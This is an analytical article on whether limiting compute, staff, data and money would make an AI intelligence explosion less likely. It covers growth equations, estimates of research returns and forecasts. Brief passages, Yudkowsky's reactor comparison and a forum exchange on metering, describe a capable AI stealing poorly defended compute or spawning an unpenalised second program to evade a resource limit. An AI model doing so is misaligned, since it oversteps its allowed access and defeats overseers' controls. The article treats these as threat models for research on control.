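# How limits on development resources affect the chance of an intelligence explosion

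## What an intelligence explosion is and what AI development consumes

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, so AI progress keeps accelerating. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI systems do some or all of the work of making their successors, which then do that work better. The loop mainly uses computing power, researchers' work, data and money, which people can measure and in principle ration. Whether rationing them would make an explosion less likely has become a practical question because the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research.

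### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument takes up a single paragraph, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reprints in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything again.

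Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably", because it leaves open how much better each new machine will be and how long it will take to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the successor designs one that is 5 points better, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Or, if each gain is as large as the last but takes twice as long to find, improvement continues forever but keeps slowing down.

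Good's conclusion follows only if gains in ability bring comparable gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the proportionality thesis. In the version Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in the intelligence of certain systems brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. J. S. Hall found a similar gap in the argument at the human level. Humans may in time be able to build their intellectual equal, and that equal may be able to build another, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. Experience in other fields gives some reason to doubt that the gains would be proportional. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers over time to keep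 up the same rate of progress, because the easy discoveries came first.

Yudkowsky illustrates the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Adding uranium bricks raised k, and inserting rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered it. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If k had reached 1.0006 without counting those delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

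The corresponding number for AI is how much further improvement each gain in ability produces when it is used to improve AI. Yudkowsky calls the case where this number is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". Nobody can calculate it the way Fermi calculated his. As Yudkowsky remarks, the comparison also fails in a way that matters for limits on resources, because uranium does not push a control rod back out, but a capable AI system may look for ways around an obstacle, including by stealing poorly defended computing power.

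### Seed AI and "foom"

Good's machine starts out far above human level, but Yudkowsky proposed a lower starting point. The glossary of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines a seed AI as one designed to understand itself and improve itself recursively. Such a system can start with little intelligence because whatever it has, "no matter how primitive", is a tool for building more, as Yudkowsky wrote in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly comes from the same writings.

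A seed AI rewrites its own program. Today's AI companies improve their models less directly. AI systems write code and run experiments, staff and AI systems choose among the results, and the company trains a new model, which can take three months or more. Each cycle uses many chips, so resources matter more to this process than they would to a program that improved mainly by editing itself.

"Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion, usually in one system or project. The word became associated with the subject in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It is unclear who used the word first, but Hanson, the sceptic, used it in the title of a post, "AI Go Foom".

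Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and emerges able to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having displaced much. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and UberTool partly to "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

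### Four notions that people run together

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several different conditions, ranging from ordinary to extreme. Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, begin with a table of definitions that distinguishes these conditions.

The most modest form is AI that helps with AI research. The output of one generation becomes an input to the next, which creates a feedback loop. Most technologies have such loops; better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. AI has had them for a long time, though the present one is unusually large. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, a leading AI company, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This shows that the loop exists, but not that progress is speeding up.

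Fully automated AI research requires more. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can, by itself and at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. Even after that point, regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work. Full automation would also not accelerate progress if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than the machines' ability to make them, although Good treated automation as sufficient.

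Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up even when the number of people and chips stays fixed. AI has advanced quickly for years, but much of that advance may reflect larger inputs, since the world's stock of AI chips has lately grown about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories two- to threefold. Progress might become self-sustaining while humans still do some of the research, provided that each improvement in AI adds enough to the total research effort. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tentatively judged that this feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration, but thought it was getting stronger.

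Capping chips and staff at their present level would create the conditions that this definition uses as its test. If the feedback loop is strong enough to pass, progress will keep accelerating under the cap, so the cap can prevent an explosion only if the loop needs growing inputs to speed up. In the near term, Chan and colleagues worry most about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and training methods drive the acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. A company can use improved software in its own research almost at once, while improved hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction.

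Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth in which capabilities become infinite by some definite date. No real system can do that. Certain growth equations produce this result if the feedback loop never weakens, but in practice it may well weaken. For example, code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can improve only twofold, whether a person or an AI rewrites it, so an acceleration that depends on such gains will be short-lived. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This looser sense is more useful for judging limits on resources, since ten years of progress in six months would be hard for any government to handle even if progress levelled off afterwards.

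### The resources

AI developers use computing power, or compute, for several purposes. One is training the models that a company deploys. A model's capability depends on the amount of training compute and on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. Efficiency has improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

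Researchers use experiment compute to search for such improvements. They test an idea at various scales to see whether it works before committing to an expensive full run. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, the experiments have to grow along with the models, and a shortage of chips slows the search no matter how many good ideas researchers have.

Research inference compute runs the AI systems that do research work ("inference" means running a model after it has been trained). With more of it, a developer can run more copies of an AI researcher or run each copy for longer. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, the chips of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the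 share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how large the share is at any laboratory, but they assume it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

Largely the same chips can do all of these jobs and also serve paying customers, so a company that runs into a limit on one use can move chips to another.

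Human researchers supply ideas, judge which experiments should get the chips, and step in where AI systems fail. Training data consists of internet text, demonstrations by experts, and increasingly the models' own attempts at tasks where a program can check the answer. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Checkable tasks ease that shortage more in mathematics and coding than in biology, where feedback often requires slow and costly work in the physical world.

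Money pays for the other resources that AI development consumes, and more capable AI brings in more money by increasing sales and raising investors' expectations. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute among these uses. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split from press reports and what was known about its models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs that produced its released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also covers two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax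 and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. These numbers are rough. OpenAI's total relies on investor documents that projected the last quarter of 2024, and the cost of one MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.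 The periods covered also end before the jump in research inference that OpenAI reported in 2026. Even if the final runs' share at OpenAI were three times the estimate, most of its R&D compute would still go to other work. A limit on a company's total compute would directly affect that work, unlike a limit on the size of training runs.

The argument for limits is that each generation of AI needs compute, researchers' work, data and money to produce the next, so limiting these resources makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The main counterargument is that people, programs and organisations outside an AI system can also improve it, using resources that a limit on the system's own development does not cover.

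## When self-improvement speeds itself up

Each improvement in AI software lets the same chips do more research, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work. Self-improvement speeds up if the first effect outweighs the second. Most of the recent models of this process compare the two effects with an equation that economists developed to study human research.

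### An equation for the growth of ideas

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. It helps explain why economies grew at a roughly constant rate through the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose exponentially. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), writes it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the technology of a whole economy. In models of AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

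The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5).

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

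(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β were 0, a staff of fixed size would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β were 0.5, the growth rate of A with the same staff would fall by 29% with each doubling of A, so each doubling would take 41% longer than the one before. Fields such as computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate, which is evidence that β is above 0. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

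Progress therefore slows if the human research staff stays the same size, and steady progress requires a growing staff. If L grows by a steady percentage each year, A's growth rate settles where the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty. There, λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is r, the returns to software research. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.2, so a staff growing by 10% a year would improve A by 12% a year. r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate r from historical data on the growth rates of L and A, even while humans still do the research.

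### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all of the research. The amount of AI labour depends on C, the compute available for running AI researchers, and on A, which determines how many of them that compute can support. Doubling either one doubles the AI workforce, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

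(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. If β is larger, growth slows. Since r is λ/β, the growth rate rises exactly when r exceeds 1. C appears only in the constant factor C^λ, so in this model changing C alters how long each doubling takes but not whether the doublings get shorter.

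Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, for example, Ord's r is 1.1, while λ/β is 1.2.

Progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because each doubling also doubles the workforce. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. If the work grows by half with each doubling, all the doublings together take eight months.

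The example ignores overlap between researchers, which the full equation includes. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. They chose this figure as a compromise between the roughly eight months it took for the efficiency of training language models to double and the roughly four months it took for the cost of running them to halve. Suppose the first doubling after full automation also takes six months and C stays fixed. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, that doubling gives the developer twice as many AI researchers, who together do 1.52 times as much effective research per month. The next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, so it takes 1.41/1.52, or 93%, as long. Each later doubling is also about 7% shorter than the one before it. With a λ of 0.3, the larger workforce does only 1.23 times as much effective research, so each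 doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 45 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 67 months | 120 months | 605 months |
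| All doublings together | 90 months | no limit | no limit |

In the first column, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings would take about 90 months in total. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Even if a real system never reaches it, the model can still describe its growth for a long time before some other limit slows it.

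The acceleration in the first column is gentle at first. A grows about 1,000-fold in 45 months, which would take 60 months at a constant pace. Someone watching only the first two or three doublings might not notice a trend.

How strongly growth accelerates depends on λ as well as r. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be 11% shorter than the last instead of 7%. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine a first doubling that takes one month because the AI workforce would be much larger than today's human one. With an r of 0.7 and no overlap between researchers' work, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

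A 1,000-fold increase in A means that the same chips can run 1,000 times as many AI researchers of the same ability, not that the AI is 1,000 times as intelligent. Ord therefore calls the process an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, and notes that nobody using this equation has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so when that brought greater gains. But he doubts that even unlimited efficiency would produce AI that is good at everything, because performance may level off on tasks without checkable answers.

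Eth and Davidson try to include gains in intelligence in their definition of software progress. They count a gain in ability as one doubling of software if it increases research output as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. This makes the model more general but harder to test, because compute savings are much easier to measure than the research value of a new ability.

### Estimates of r

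The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this shortcut with more careful statistical methods. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much playing strength each new version gains. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes.

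Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 data points gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut overestimated r almost threefold because it works well only when both quantities have grown steadily or λ is fairly large. The fit put λ at only 0.39, and efficiency jumped in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. With the fitted values, an AI that did all of its own research would take about 6% longer for each doubling than for the one before, but r could also be above 1 given the margin of error. The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of research effort, since running more tests takes computing power as well as ideas.

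For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Before using the data, they assumed almost nothing about r, giving it a 90% range of about 0.03 to 37. A single observation narrowed that range considerably.

| Kind of software | Efficiency doubled every | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
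|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that search for a solution to a logical formula) | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

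All four middle estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the data behind it are thin. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The figures also measure different things: the compute needed to train a system for computer vision, and the amount of data needed for reinforcement learning. The feedback loop depends instead on the compute needed to run an AI researcher.

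Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the same work, gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. It treats the chess result as weak evidence against a runaway loop and finds no strong evidence for one in the other fields. Software still looks more promising than research in general. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy imply an r of about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same data, but they also found that the data barely show any effect of researcher numbers on productivity, so even this low figure depends on assuming that the right people were counted.

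Eth and Davidson built their estimate on these results in March 2025. They started with an r of about 1.4 for computer vision and cited preliminary work at Epoch AI suggesting that r was at least as high for language models. As a rough check, they also looked at algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7% a year. That implies an r of about 4, though they advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

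Eth and Davidson then adjusted their estimate of r upward twice. Training efficiency figures leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and better software around the model, and including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might plausibly double it again. These adjustments gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would not.

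That final range covers very different futures. Suppose the first doubling takes one month, as they assume, again with no overlap between researchers. At an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software improves 13-fold in the first year. At an r of 2, all the doublings together take less than four months. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody intervenes. The adjustments that produced the range for r are judgements, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

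Later work adds less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of papers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge that both their model and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some of these analyses assumed too little software progress, and correcting that would make an explosion look more likely. But the analyses also ignored improvements that pay off mainly in very large training runs, which may be hard to find without more compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the data are too weak and the models too poorly specified for more estimates of this kind to settle the matter, and recommends targeted experiments instead.

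### How long one trip around the loop takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so each improvement speeds up research immediately. In reality, AI researchers have to find an improvement, test it and build it into a system before that system can help find the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and in August 2026 he showed that it matters a great deal.

He compares the process to a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder each time it goes around the loop, but each trip through the air takes time. If the microphone is 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. Those steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes them well enough, but in AI development the steps can last months or years.

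If every trip around the feedback loop takes the same time, A cannot become infinite by any finite date, however strong the feedback is. Only a finite number of trips fit into the time available, and each adds a finite amount. In the six-month example, suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, but that the AI researchers' improvements take effect only once every three months. Under the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after about 90 months. With the three-month loop, A has grown about two-million-fold by then, and its growth is still speeding up.

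The generation time may also shrink, since more efficient AI systems take less time to train. Ord's theorem covers this case. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive trips, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in A that they bring. A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum of all the T's is finite, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period; and
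- the sum of all the ΔA's is infinite, so that the gains have no upper limit.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many trips happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot sum to infinity. If the second fails, A never passes a certain level, no matter how many trips happen. If both hold, infinitely many trips end by some date and raise A past every level before then.

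Both conditions must hold for a singularity. If trips around the loop take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity however fast the gains grow. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two months, and adding the same small amount to A each time is enough to produce a singularity. A singularity therefore depends mainly on how fast the loop shortens. Ord expects that strong feedback will normally produce growth without a singularity, because it seems very unlikely that the generation time would approach zero.

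Eth and Davidson concluded that the time needed to train new models would more likely delay an explosion than block it. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, the next run could take a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. This is the situation in Ord's theorem where the T's have a finite sum. It requires r to stay above 1 even though some of the efficiency gains go into speed. It also requires training times to keep falling indefinitely, whereas Ord expects them to reach a minimum.

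The feedback loops in AI development run at very different speeds. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving how models are trained takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed.

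The effect of a minimum generation time depends on how much each trip raises A. If each trip multiplies A by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential once the minimum is reached. Suppose every trip raises A by half. With six-month trips A grows 2.25-fold a year, and with one-month trips it grows 130-fold. If the minimum is a month, growth accelerates until trips take a month and then stays at 130-fold a year.

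Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. For his threshold, he uses a number that works like k in Fermi's reactor and measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress gets harder. A gain cannot multiply by more than this number in one development cycle, however fast the research goes. With a value of 1.2 and a three-month cycle, for example, it can grow by at most 20% every three months, and only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can raise that limit.

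Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold under such limits, in four phases numbered 0 to 3. In phase 0, humans do all the research and A grows exponentially. In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth accelerates. Phase 2 begins when the generation time can't fall any further. A then grows exponentially again, but much faster than in phase 0. In phase 3, AI approaches some upper limit and A levels off.

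Jones's equation puts no upper limit on progress, since in it ideas get harder to find but never run out. In reality, there must be a limit to how far AI can improve on any fixed stock of chips, and r has to fall below 1 before AI reaches it. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think this limit lies just above the level of the first AI systems able to do all AI research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. The largest AI models of early 2025 had used close to 100 times as many in training, which suggests much more efficient training is possible.

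Measurements during phase 1 could easily mislead an observer. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard model would suggest a coming singularity, but growth rates could keep rising this way forever without A becoming infinite by any date. Ord concludes that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

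## The argument that limiting resources makes an explosion less likely

Compute (C) is the easiest quantity in the growth equation for people to change. A government can restrict how many chips a company uses for AI research, but it cannot decide how quickly ideas get harder to find.

In an early exchange on an internet forum, a commenter asked why developers couldn't limit an AI's computing resources or its level of self-improvement. Someone replied that "level of self-improvement" is very hard to define and that it isn't clear how limited resources relate to limited abilities. The discussion then turned to building the limit into the AI's goals. The AI would gain nothing by becoming more than 90% sure of its answer, and it would lose points for using more computing power. Someone objected that the AI could create a second program without that penalty and have it do the work. The reply was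 that both programs would run inside the same closed box, where the developers could meter everything. Metering works only as long as the AI can't get out of the box.

The point about abilities has held up well. Algorithms have improved so much that a compute budget slightly too small to train GPT-2 in 2019 could now train many such models, so a fixed amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of ability.

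### What the limit applies to

A limit can apply to one AI system, to one developer or to the whole world.

Limiting one system means capping the compute it may spend on improving itself. The forum commenters had this kind of limit in mind. It suits a seed AI that edits its own program, but it is harder to apply to a series of models. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) points out that a recursively improving program may replace most of its code between generations, which makes it unclear what "self" refers to. Yampolskiy suggests thinking of it as a system that tries to create a different, better system. If every new model gets a fresh budget, a company can obey the limit on each model while the series keeps improving.

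Limiting a developer means capping all the compute it uses for research, including experiments, training and running AI researchers. C in the growth equation fits this case best. The developer can't get around such a cap by moving chips from one kind of research to another, but the chips it gives up may go to a competitor.

Limiting the world's total would close that gap, and a natural shortage could have the same effect. An early forum post, *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, considered the possibility that chips stop improving, which might leave the compute for a self-improving AI unaffordable for generations. Such a shortage would affect every developer without enforcement, whereas a cap needs governments to agree on it and check that companies comply.

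### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. An explosion needs a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself.
2. Each round of improvement consumes the limited resource.
3. Gains in efficiency cannot make up for the shortage.
4. The limit covers every place from which improvements can come.

An intelligence explosion requires a strong loop almost by definition. Weak loops are common in computing. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that makes other programs faster works on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. More computing power would only make it reach that point sooner.

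A feedback loop can also depend on growing resources, since better AI earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the loop in which AI improves its own software, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops add 0.4, progress accelerates, but a freeze on chips and other purchased inputs would leave only the 0.7 and stop the acceleration. The argument is therefore sound for an explosion that depends on the economic loops. If the software loop alone has a strength of 1.1, progress continues to accelerate despite a freeze.

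The premise about consumption is true of compute only in a limited sense. Every round of improvement needs chips but does not use them up, so the chips that ran this month's experiments can also run next month's. A cap on chips therefore limits how much work a developer can do in a month, but not how much it can do in total. A developer could, however, exhaust a cap on total spending or total computations.

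The most contested premise is that efficiency cannot make up for the shortage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth. On a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce can grow only through these gains, and without them progress would slow as it does with a human staff of fixed size.

The last premise fails if people, programs or organisations that the limit does not cover can do the improving instead.

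### What a smaller budget does in the growth equation

In the standard model, with AI doing all the research, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to C^λ A^(λ−β). Halving C divides this rate by 2^λ at every level of A. With a λ of 0.6, every doubling of A takes about 1.5 times as long (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52). In the earlier example with a β of 0.5, where r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 9.1 months instead of 6. Each later doubling is still 7% shorter than the one before, because that ratio depends only on λ and β. Halving C therefore delays the explosion but does not prevent it, and all the doublings together take about 136 months instead of 90.

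Efficiency gains also gradually offset the cut. Once A has grown 64-fold, which takes about 46 months, progress is as fast as it was just before the cut, since 64^0.1 equals 2^0.6. The recovery is much slower if r is only just above 1. With a β of 0.55, A would have to grow 4,096-fold for progress to regain its earlier speed.

Taken literally, the model implies that a cap slows the feedback loop but has no effect on whether it can run away. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that r exceeds 1 should still think so after a 90% cut in chips. The table shows how many months A takes to grow about 1,000-fold in two of the examples used earlier. In both, the first doubling would take six months on the present stock of chips. The top row assumes that the developer's compute grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has recently.

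| Compute for AI research | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | r = 0.6 (λ = 0.3, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 22 months | 51 months |
| Frozen at its present level | 45 months | 121 months |
| Halved, then frozen | 68 months | 149 months |
| Cut by 90%, then frozen | 178 months | 242 months |

A freeze has no effect on the first day, because the developer still has the same number of chips. The effect grows as the developer goes without the chips it would have bought. With a λ of 0.6, one year's growth in chips would by itself double the pace of research (3.3^0.6 ≈ 2.0), so after a year of the freeze the developer does research at less than half the speed it would have reached otherwise. A reduction slows research at once, but the developer keeps the models it has already trained, so it can still use its best AI researcher, though it can run fewer copies.

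The equation may understate the effect of a cut, because it leaves out how long each trip around the loop takes. If training takes up nearly all of that time and each new model needs a fixed amount of computation, halving the number of chips would double the length of each trip. If each trip raises A by half, lengthening the shortest possible trip from one month to two would reduce the final exponential growth in Ord's picture from 130-fold a year to 11-fold. A company could avoid part of this slowdown by training smaller models, but they would be somewhat less capable.

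### A forecast with compute held constant

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives the most detailed forecast of what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips. The forecast starts when a company fully automates its AI research by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour. From that point on, compute stays constant and AI improves only through better software.

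Davidson and Houlden use a version of Jones's equation in which research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Their middle case gives labour and experiments equal weight, so r becomes half of λ/β. As in the simpler model, the amount of compute affects only the speed. Halving the chips that run AI researchers and those that run experiments makes each doubling take 1.5 times as long, again assuming a λ of 0.6.

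Davidson and Houlden also add a ceiling on how far software can improve, which Jones's equation lacks. In their model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress may therefore speed up at first, but it slows once r drops below 1.

They ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for four quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
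| How many times faster software improves just after automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on AI labour (at 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress 1.23 times as fast) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. In about 40%, at least three years of progress happened in four months. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. With compute frozen, all progress has to come from software, so "three years of progress" means six years of software progress at the recent pace.

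These probabilities cover what happens after full automation, not how likely a company is to achieve it. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check their safety or assess legal risks. The inputs are partly guesses. For the initial speed-up, they drew on surveys of AI researchers and on a simple calculation from their own model, which gave a factor of 15, but they chose 8 as their middle value. They are least sure of the distance to the ceiling, which they estimated by comparing AI training with human learning and then listing ways to improve on the human brain. A variant of the model in which AI takes over research gradually gave about the same chance of three years of progress in one year, but raised the chance of ten years in one to 32%.

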